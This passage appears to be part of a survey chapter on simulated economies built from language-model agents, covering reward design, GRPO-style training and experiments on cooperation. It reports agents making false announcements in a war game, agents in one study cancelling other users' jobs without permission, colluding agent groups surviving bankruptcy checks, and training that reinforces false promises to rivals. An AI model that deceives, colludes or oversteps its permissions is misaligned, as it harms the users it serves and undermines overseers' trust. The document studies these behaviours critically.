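Once the program has five valid actions, it clears the market. If every firm posts 2.00, each sells 6 units, takes in 12 coins, pays 6 for the goods and 2 in overhead, and earns 4. If one firm posts 1.90 and has bought 30 units, it sells to every customer and earns $30 \times 0.90 - 2 = 25$. A rival that bought nothing that day loses its overhead of 2, while one that bought 6 units is 8 coins poorer and has unsold stock. With only its usual 6 units, the firm that cut its price would have earned 3.40, so a firm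 gains from a price cut only if it has bought extra stock beforehand.

The order of moves matters too. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, households act one after another, and each sees the state the previous one left. Under that rule, the last of the five firms could see the other four prices and undercut them by a cent. Regmi and colleagues use two clocks, so the town advances an hour at a time while agents wake and act at different moments within the hour.

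The ledger subtracts each payment from one account and adds it to another. At a price of 2.00, the buyers pay 60 coins in total, and the firms pass on 30 to their supplier, spend 10 on overhead and keep 20. In the Pokhara town, money enters only through a tourist account and leaves only through a government account. Regmi and colleagues compared the recorded total with the sum of all agents' balances at each of 41,328 hourly steps and found no discrepancy. They also checked that the change in each agent's balance equaled the sum of its own transactions. This second check catches errors that cancel out in the total, such as a wage paid to the wrong person. Accounting errors are especially harmful in training. If canceled orders were refunded twice, for example, a model rewarded for profit might learn to cancel orders.

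Finally, the program calculates the rewards. In *Agent Bazaar*, firm $i$ receives

$$r_i = p_i\,q_i^{\text{sold}} - c\,q_i^{\text{buy}} - f - \tau C_i,$$

where $p_i$ is its price, $q_i^{\text{sold}}$ and $q_i^{\text{buy}}$ are the units it sold and bought, $c$ is the unit cost, $f$ is the overhead, and $\tau$ is a tax on its cash $C_i$. The tax rate is 5% and firms start with 500 coins, so on the first day the tax takes 25 coins, over six times what a firm earns at the shared price of 2.00. The five-firm example leaves the tax out, but it will be useful for explaining baselines below.

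### Design choices that decide what pays

Suppose each buyer sees only some of the five firms, chosen at random. If each sees one, a firm that cuts its price to 1.90 still averages 6 buyers and earns 3.40 instead of 4, so undercutting lowers its profit. If each sees three, the same firm averages 18 buyers and earns 14.20. If each sees all five, it earns 25. This agrees with *Agent Bazaar*, where letting buyers compare more firms led to more bankruptcies. But a firm whose buyers can't compare prices has little reason to keep its own low. Sellers can also have a limited view of the market. In the Pokhara town, agents perceive only what is within 80 meters, so a café owner may never learn of a price cut across town.

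Private messages let two firms agree on a price without the buyers or other firms finding out. A designer needs this channel to study secret agreements, but could prevent such agreements by making every message public. Common training methods reinforce a reply as a whole, so if a firm's reply contains both a false promise to a rival and a profitable price, training makes both more likely.

In *Agent Bazaar*, a firm leaves for good when its cash drops below zero, so firms can also use low prices to outlast their rivals. At a shared price of 1.10, each firm loses 1.40 a day. A firm with 10 coins closes on the eighth day, while one with 500 can hold out for almost a year and then charge what it likes. Bankruptcy also limits how much a firm can lose, so a firm that is almost out of cash has little reason to avoid gambling.

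Training episodes are usually short because every simulated day takes computing time. *Agent Bazaar* trains on 32 days and tests on 365, so a strategy that first fails in the third month would never fail in training. Short runs can also hide slow changes in wealth. Regmi and colleagues found that agents' wealth ranks barely changed over two weeks (a correlation of 0.96 with their starting ranks) but changed more in their single run of 26 weeks (0.75).

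Designers also choose whose success counts. A mixed reward gives each agent part of its own result and part of the group's average:

$$r_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r.$$

When one firm undercuts and the other four buy nothing, the firms' average profit drops from 4 to 3.40. An undercutter judged on a single day gets $25 - 21.6w$, compared with 4 for holding the price. Undercutting is worse than holding the price only when $w$ exceeds about 0.97, so the reward must depend almost entirely on the group to discourage it. But a group made up only of firms is a cartel. If the average included the buyers, the price would not affect it, because with 30 sales a day a lower price only moves coins from firms to buyers.

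### Assembling an economy from parts

Mi and colleagues designed EconGym so that researchers can set up such environments by choosing roles and then what makes the decisions in each one. The platform supplies the observations, actions and rewards. The table lists four of EconGym's eleven roles.

| Role | Observes | Decides | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household that ages | its assets, education and age, and economy-wide statistics | work, saving and investment | utility from consumption and work |
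| Pension authority | public debt, wages, prices and national output | retirement age, contributions and pension growth | a fund that lasts |
| Commercial bank | the central bank's rules, deposits and loans | interest rates for savers and borrowers | the margin between them |
| Firm with market power | capital, labor, productivity, and its last price and wage | price and wage | profit |

Decisions in these roles can come from reinforcement learning, language models, imitation of survey data, formulas from economics, experts' rules of thumb, or replays of real policies. Mi and colleagues describe 25 tasks, from pension reform to price-fixing among a few firms. In a test with an aging population, a pension authority trained by reinforcement learning kept its fund going for 165 years, nearly 100 years longer than one that fixed the retirement age at 67. A language model in the same role achieved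 higher well-being per person, but its fund ran out sooner.

The results changed when three authorities shared an economy. With language models setting taxes, pensions and interest rates, the economy lasted 7 years, and with a standard learning algorithm in all three roles it lasted 5. It lasted 78 years when a textbook formula set taxes, a learned policy set pensions and a language model acted as the central bank. Mi and colleagues conclude that AI works best when economic methods guide it. But economies with a single authority that followed a standard rule lasted 68 to 76 years, so the gain in lifespan over economics alone was small. The households in these tests also imitated answers to a 2022 American survey and did not adapt to new policies.

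### How a score changes a language model

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a short piece of text) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Policy-gradient* methods sample replies, score them, and adjust the model's weights so that replies with better scores become more likely. These methods don't need a formula for how the market responds to a price, which is useful because such a formula is hard to write when other language models take part in the market.

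The simplest such method is REINFORCE. It moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (G_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of reply $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, and its gradient points toward weights that make the reply more likely. $G_t$ is the *return*, the sum of the current and later rewards, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$. The *advantage* is the return minus the *baseline* $b_t$. A positive advantage makes a reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

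The cash tax shows why a baseline helps. A firm with 500 coins pays 25 in tax whatever price it posts, so on a single day it gets −21 for holding its price and 0 for undercutting. Without a baseline, REINFORCE would make no update after undercutting, the better choice, and would lower the probability of holding or of any other choice that lost money. Subtracting the average result removes the tax and leaves the difference between the choices. Because the probabilities of all replies add up to 1, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the reply.

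*Proximal policy optimization*, an older standard method, trains a second network to predict the return and uses its prediction as the baseline. This *critic* is usually about as large as the model itself, which takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO) to avoid it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

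$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the program runs the same morning four times for one firm while its rivals stay at 2.00. The returns are 4, 25, −2 and 4, with a mean of 7.75 and a standard deviation of about 10.3.

| The firm's choice | Return | Return minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| post 2.00, buy 6 units | 4 | −3.75 | −0.37 |
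| post 1.90, buy 30 units | 25 | +17.25 | +1.68 |
| post 2.10, buy nothing | −2 | −9.75 | −0.95 |
| post 2.00, buy 6 units | 4 | −3.75 | −0.37 |

Training on this group makes undercutting more likely. Holding the price becomes less likely even though it earned a profit, because undercutting earned more.

Dividing by the standard deviation tends to give more weight to groups whose scores barely differ, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the four returns were 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.04, the last would get an advantage of +1.73, slightly more than the firm that took over the whole market got. Yuan and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide. If all samples in a group earn the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity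 of its rewards.

GRPO also limits how far the model moves at each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when sampled. GRPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big) - \beta D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a successful token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no additional gain from that batch. The penalty for drifting needs care. *Agent Bazaar* first used a simple measure of drift that can be negative for individual tokens. The penalty then sometimes rewarded the model for drifting, and its policy collapsed. Squaring the measure solved the problem.

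*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses no such penalty and updates the model only once on each batch. The ratio $\rho$ is then 1 and the limit never applies, so this version of GRPO amounts to REINFORCE with the group's mean as its baseline. All sessions in a group share the same random events, so no session earns a higher reward just because it drew luckier events.

Running the same morning several times in an economy requires several copies of the whole market. *Agent Bazaar* instead uses the method from *REINFORCE++* (2025), which can work with one reply per prompt because it compares each result with the whole batch. In a test on general chat tasks, this method scored 46.7 with one reply per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. But firms in a market, unlike chat prompts, start with different bank balances, so a batch average mixes rich and poor firms and effects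 such as the cash tax no longer cancel out.

### Credit for later consequences

The lesson from the four samples covers only one day. Suppose that after one firm undercuts, all five match at 1.10 for the next nine days. Each then sells 6 units at a margin of 0.10 and loses 1.40 a day. The undercutter's total is $25 - 9 \times 1.4 = 12.4$. If everyone had held the price at 2.00, it would have earned $10 \times 4 = 40$. The discount $\gamma$ determines which of these outcomes training favors.

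| Discount $\gamma$ | Return from undercutting | Return from holding | Favored by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today only) | 25.0 | 4.0 | undercutting |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 8.0 | undercutting |
| 0.9 | 17.3 | 26.1 | holding |
| 1 (all ten days equally) | 12.4 | 40.0 | holding |

The model learns to undercut instead of holding its price when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.83. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), holding the price earns more only if at least four more days follow. In a ten-day episode, undercutting therefore earns more from day seven on, because the simulation ends before losses from the price war cancel the gain.

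Learning to hold the price may not be a good result, though. Five firms that share the buyers equally can cover their costs at a price of about 1.33, so at 2.00 the buyers pay 20 coins a day more than the firms need.

GRPO was designed for single replies to questions, and extending it to many days is not straightforward. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual extension, which gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If a group contains one undercutting episode and one peaceful one, the mean return over ten days is 26.2, and all ten of the undercutter's decisions get an advantage of −13.8. These include its decisions to match at 1.10 once the price war had begun, even though posting 2.00 alone on those days would have cost it 2 coins instead of 1.40.

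Yuan and colleagues credit each decision only with the rewards that come after it. They add up these rewards and then subtract the average of all such sums in the group, whereas *DeepSeekMath* normalized each reward before adding. In a market with steady profits, subtracting this average creates noise. A firm that earns 4 a day for ten days has a return of 40 on the first day and 4 on the last, so its early decisions look good and its late ones look bad, regardless of their quality. Tran and Yu avoid this by comparing each decision only with decisions made in the same period of the group's other sessions.

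Even that does not help the firm in the price war. On day two it can expect to lose 12.6 over the remaining nine days, while its counterpart outside the price war can expect to earn 36. Its decision to match gets an advantage of −24.3 because it is compared with a firm in a different situation. Sessions that begin identically drift apart, so a group average becomes a worse baseline as an episode goes on. *ToolVerse* (2026) separates a turn's immediate result from its later effects, but it still compares each turn with the same turn in other runs. A critic can take the state of the market into account and predict a loss for any firm in a price war. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reintroduces a critic for this reason. It passes credit from turn to turn and then divides it among the tokens within each turn. However, the critic requires the extra network that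 GRPO was meant to avoid.

### Rivals, curricula and cost

A model can't learn about retaliation if its training rivals never retaliate, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If the other four firms stayed at 2.00 forever, undercutting would earn 25 every day, or 250 in ten days. In Tran and Yu's experiments, a small model trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, while the same model trained with $\gamma = 0$ learned to undercut.

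When the rivals are also learning, an estimate can be out of date as soon as the model has used it. The undercutter's advantage of +17.25 was correct while the others charged 2.00. If all five firms are copies of the model and the update moves them all to 1.90, each earns 3.40. The next update may then favor 1.80, which would earn 22 against rivals at 1.90, and later updates may favor still lower prices. Each cut would raise a firm's profit if its rivals kept their previous prices, but all five firms earn less because they all cut together.

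*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, since the opponent improves along with the model, though the changing opponent also makes learning noisier. Learning is also harder when players have different roles. For example, if one firm buys its goods at 1 and another at 1.50, they earn 4 and 1 at a shared price of 2.00. If both are judged against their average of 2.50, the low-cost firm's decisions always look good and the other firm's always look bad. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains models on two-player games, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each role, as do Yuan and colleagues.

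A model trained against frozen rivals may learn to exploit their particular weaknesses. Scripted rivals let researchers decide exactly how the market responds to a price cut. A designer can also change the mix of rivals as the model improves. *Agent Bazaar* starts with five firms, all instructed to keep their prices above cost, and replaces some of them with ordinary competitors as more firms survive.

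Training this way takes a lot of computing. That training run lasted 27 rounds of 32 episodes, each with 32 days and five firms, or up to 138,000 replies in total. It took about 24 hours for a model with 9 billion weights, even though the training adjusted only a small add-on with 1.3% as many weights and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. These shortcuts may affect the results, since a model that answers immediately might set different prices from one that reasons first. Observation can also take a lot of computing. Regmi and colleagues' 91 runs used 21.5 billion tokens, or about 8,800 for each decision.

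### Selecting agents without training the model

In *Economy of Minds*, all the agents share one frozen model, and payments between them take the place of gradient updates. The agents solve problems in mathematics, finance, science and engineering. One of an agent's prompts determines when it enters the auction for the next action, and another determines what it does if it wins. At each step, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward from the task.

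Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and the answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 6, so it gains 1. The checker pays 6 and collects the reward, so it gains 4. If the answer is wrong and earns nothing, only the checker loses money. The others are affected later, when the checker has gone bankrupt and perhaps nobody will pay 6 for the executor's work. Return-based training would assign blame to all three immediately, whereas here blame moves back one buyer at a time over many tasks.

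Between tasks, agents pay rent, and those with negative wealth disappear. The language model writes new agents by varying the prompts of rich agents or correcting the prompts of failed ones. A newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors, so that it gets to act at least once, and its bid then stays fixed. An agent that bids more than its turn is worth goes bankrupt, while one that bids less makes a profit and its offspring enter with slightly higher bids. Under certain assumptions, this drives the surviving bids toward the true value of acting. In practice, fixed bids worked better than bids that agents could adjust.

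In its best run on a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, although each agent could write only short replies. The mean across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% officially reported for the same model working alone. On financial research, the population's mean was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools. This mean fell to 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without copying successful agents, and 26.0% without correcting failed ones. Most of the improvement on that task therefore seems to come from rewriting and selecting prompts, and less from the market that decides which agent acts.

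Since the model stays frozen, the population can find better ways to use the model's abilities but cannot give it new ones. Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily remove agents that cheat. Payments within a colluding group cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money in its dealings with outsiders.

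## Cooperation and lying among off-the-shelf models in small games

The simplest way to find out how an off-the-shelf model treats others is to put it in a game with known payoffs and count its choices. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, GovSim, in which five language model agents share a resource such as a fishery and decide each month how much to take.

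The lake in GovSim holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If five fishers take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock recovers only to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for another catch of 60. Most models of the time emptied the lake, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. Agents did better when they could talk, and when their prompts made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catch. Overfishing in GovSim may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than selfishness, and the same may be true of failures to cooperate in many later experiments.

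### Strategies written as code

GovSim queries a model for every decision, which makes large groups expensive to simulate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy in plain words and then translate it into a short program. The program reads the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". It can play any number of games without further queries, and a developer can read it before using it.

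They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. Groups of 4 to 256 strategies played 20 rounds of three games, with each strategy given only the number of players that had cooperated in the previous round. One game was a version of the common fund described earlier. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The third involved a shared stock that regrows, much like the fishery.

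The models responded differently to the same instruction. In the common-fund game, the group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT cooperated in about two thirds of situations, and Gemini's in 39%. With four players, a typical group-minded strategy from Gemini contributed only if all three others had just done so, while those from the other two models needed only about one other contributor. But Gemini's selfish strategies were also milder, so all-selfish Gemini groups still did fairly well. Gemini did not have this advantage in the shared-stock game, where groups of 64 group-minded Gemini strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

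Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
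| Benefit if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the common fund, part of this decline follows from the payoffs, since a contributor gets back half of each coin in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to be entirely group-minded by chance, and the high earnings of those groups then attract imitators. Scripted players would probably show a similar effect of size, so the result is more informative about large anonymous groups than about language models. Because the prompts assigned the attitudes, the experiment can't show which attitude a model would adopt by itself.

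### Four mechanisms for cooperation

The players in these games couldn't recognize one another or make agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they can. Tewolde summarized the results in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told every agent to maximize its own points.

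The agents played four social dilemmas. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Another game was a three-player common fund. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 points and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each seller has a reason to undercut the other until both prices reach 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns without seeing the first player's choice.

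Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game.

With *repetition*, the same agents meet again and remember the last three rounds. The chance of another round is 80%, above the 50% needed for a grim-trigger strategy to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma.

With *reputation*, agents change partners every round and see a record of what the new partner did before. A new partner may therefore punish an agent for having defected against someone else. The shorter version of the record covers only the partner's own recent games, while the longer version adds those of the partner's former partners, their partners, and so on.

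With *mediation*, an agent can let a third party choose for it. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2 points and refusing earns at most 1. If the other agent refuses, delegating earns the same as defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than refusing.

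With *contracts*, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. For example, an agent that defects against a cooperator could owe that cooperator 2 points. Defecting alone then earns $3-2=1$ and cooperating alone earns $0+2=2$, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

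Every combination of models ran three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.227 | not tested |
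| Reputation, shorter record | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Earlier studies found that reasoning models cooperate less than others, but here the newer models without reasoning defected too. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most games. The defections are weak evidence of greed, because defecting is the correct choice for an agent told to maximize its own points in a single round.

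Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and a sufficiently complete reputation record can all support full cooperation as an equilibrium in these games. As in any repeated dilemma, the agents still have to settle on that equilibrium instead of universal defection. Contracts seem to have made this easy, since one good proposal was often enough and the agents usually voted for it and accepted it. GPT-4o and Qwen, however, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when a good one was available.

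Scores can be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. In the common-fund game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, although it would have received 1 point if everyone had defected. That average varied widely between runs, but it shows that an agent can sign contracts that raise the total and leave that agent worse off.

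The right-hand column of the table comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The few cooperators died out when the game had no mechanism to support cooperation, but cooperation became almost universal with repetition, mediation or contracts, because cooperating then earned more. Willis and colleagues, whose large groups had no such mechanism, found that selfishness spread when users copied successful users. The two studies used different models and games, but both suggest that selection spreads whichever behavior earns more under the rules.

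Tewolde also describes a follow-up experiment related to the old argument about cooperating with a copy of oneself. Models cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions. But they responded much the same whether the similarity score came from a relevant test or was arbitrary, and they tended to overestimate how similar other models were to them. A dishonest agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

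### Why a longer record did not help

The average score was lower with the longer record, although in theory that record should be more useful. If an agent's new partner defected last round, that partner may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a known cheat, and only the history of the player it defected against can show which.

Tewolde suggests that models do best when they can easily see how a mechanism changes their decision, a property he calls "strategic legibility". An agent can see directly how a contract changes the payoffs, but it has to interpret a history, and extra history may only distract it. The models' written reasoning gives this idea some support, because they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

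The results for individual games fit the clutter explanation less well. Almost two thirds of the gap between the two records comes from the trust game, where agents achieved 67% of the possible gain with the shorter record and 43% with the longer one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 41% and 36%. Tewolde and colleagues also ran that game with different history lengths and chances of another round. Across all five settings, the agents averaged about 1.44 points with either record.

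They also tested a stag hunt, a game in which an agent gains by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate too. Agents scored 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with the shorter record and 4.89 with the longer one, and no model scored above 5. The longer record lowered scores only slightly compared with the shorter one in this game, where agents had no temptation to cheat.

Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A good reputation is worth little if others don't reward it, however clear the record is. The models may have lacked a shared rule for judging conduct, such as that punishing a cheat doesn't make an agent a cheat, a possibility Tewolde also mentions. The longer record gives models the facts they need to apply such a rule but doesn't establish one.

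Another puzzling result may be due to the scoring method. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the shorter record cooperated less as the chance of another round increased, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and gave early rounds more weight when that chance was low. If agents cooperate most in the first round, before anyone has a history, this weighting alone would produce higher cooperation scores when another round was unlikely.

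One could test the clutter explanation directly by replacing the long record with a one-word rating and, separately, padding the short record with irrelevant text. If clutter is the main problem, the rating should help and the padding should hurt. If models don't reward good conduct, neither change should matter much.

### Unfamiliar partners and separate users

Agents outside a laboratory will often meet partners they know nothing about. The 2024 Concordia contest, run with the Concordia toolkit, tested how agents handle this. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code for functions such as memory and planning. The teams practiced on published scenarios, and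 the organizers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, with tasks such as haggling over fruit, joining a strike or negotiating an alliance between villages. An agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a visitor among strangers with their own habits.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, the theoretical minimum and maximum. Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline agent that tried to act rationally. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the low scores may be partly due to overfitting. The contest used one small model that is now old, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Testing agents on unseen scenarios and partners is still good practice.

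*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user their own agent with having one agent, the coordinator, serve everybody. The experiment used five recent models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get their fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each booking meant moving another patient. The table gives results for two Claude models when agents could message each other.

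| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Shared codebase, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and moved patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Selfishness explains less of this gap than one might expect, because many agents in the computing task never did anything. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others improved results at every group size. Teams with such an agent beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight when told to rank jobs by value.

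At the clinic, agents often offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both higher than either coordinator's rate without those instructions. Messaging didn't always help, as Opus 5 teams did better with only the shared calendar and patient notes than when they could also message each other.

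In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group had a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as separate agents did. When a team completed its order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the request in 94–99% of runs, but the message had reached that agent's prompt in only 47–67%. When the researchers reran failed cases and made agents read their messages before paying, Opus 5 teams succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without this change. Many of the failures therefore happened because agents paid before reading their messages.

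The coordinator also had more information, since it received every user's request in a single prompt. The comparison changes both the number of agents and the information each one has, so it can't isolate the effect of conflicting interests.

Even agents with the same goal can fail by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they spread their requests. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the prompts contained no number, 5.12 when all nine prompts contained the same number, and 7.25 when each contained a different one. The different numbers probably gave otherwise identical agents a way to choose differently. They didn't make the agents more generous, since the total share of requests going to the most popular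 option was almost the same as with a common number. The method also worked with a Gemini model but not with Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

### False statements

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) looked for deception in a war game about sustainability. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini build industry and armies, and all of them lose if they use up a shared natural resource. Each agent can announce whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did.

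When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements were false, compared with 65% when it said that lying was allowed. In most of the false announcements, the agent made a threat it didn't carry out or attacked a different target from the one it had announced. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4–2% of announcements.

The 44% figure probably overestimates deliberate deception. An agent announces its plan in one turn and acts in the next, after seeing new information about its neighbors' armies. If it calls off an attack because its target has rearmed, this counts as a lie even though the agent may have meant what it said. The rise to 65% is harder to explain this way, since permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often. A better test would ask each agent privately for its plan when it makes the announcement and compare the two.

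Without a record of past honesty, 40% of agents survived when lying was allowed and 26% when it was not. Giving agents a short summary of how truthful each neighbor had been raised both figures and eliminated the runs in which the resource ran out, although agents made false announcements about as often as before. The summary's success fits Tewolde's idea that simple information is easier to use, but the game is too different from *CoopEval* to test that idea.

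Some other results should be read with caution, partly because the prompts misled the agents into thinking that they could restore the resource. The paper's abstract says that telling agents how much of the resource was left reduced its depletion, but in the detailed results, agents who started with plenty preserved 73% of it without this information and 57% with it. The researchers did the study at a 72-hour workshop, used one model and ran some conditions only a few times.

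An agent can also act unethically without lying. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) studies this with MoralSim, which places the prisoner's dilemma and the common-fund game in stories where the action with the highest payoff is also wrong. Such a story might involve two firms that each save money by breaking a promise to customers. The models differed widely in how often they gave up money to do the right thing, and none did so consistently. Their choices also depended on the story, the other player's behavior and whether the agent risked going out of business. A model's behavior in one story is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, even when the payoffs have the same structure.

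### What small games can isolate

Small games are especially good at showing the effect of a single rule. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs, and varied only the trading rule. The best possible result in each period was three trades with a combined gain of 120. Four models each played ten five-period markets under every rule.

The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain when a central program collected all bids and matched them, but only 56.4% when it paired buyers and sellers at random and gave each pair one chance to agree. Buyers got 84% of the gain when sellers posted prices, compared with 14% when buyers posted them, apparently because the agents that posted prices made their offers too generous.

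Which model did best also depended on the trading rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain with central matching and 81% in pairs, but 35% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or make a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% in the continuous auction and 33% in pairs. A researcher who tested only one rule could have mistaken its effect for a general strength or weakness of the model.

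This precision depends on keeping games short and simple. Chupilkin's markets last five periods and Willis and colleagues' games 20 rounds, so they can't show a debt that becomes unpayable after a year or a seller that builds trust for months before cheating. Agents that can only cooperate or defect also can't misbehave in ways the designer didn't foresee. In the computing task of *Worse Together*, agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Groups where this happened usually scored higher than other groups in the same scenario. The agents could do this only because they had real tools for managing jobs. Longer simulations with wages, laws and votes allow more kinds of unforeseen misconduct.

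Familiarity is harder to rule out, since a model may be repeating a textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and labeled the actions with neutral codes, but a model can still recognize the payoffs. With repetition, agents achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 36% in the traveler's dilemma, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But they achieved 89% in a version of the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tested AI agents on before, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The traveler's dilemma may also simply be harder, since it has four possible prices instead of two actions.

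## Training models to cooperate in small games

Tewolde and colleagues tested agents whose weights stayed fixed. When agents are instead trained with reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, cooperation usually declines unless the training method or the mix of partners prevents it.

### Why self-interested learners end up defecting

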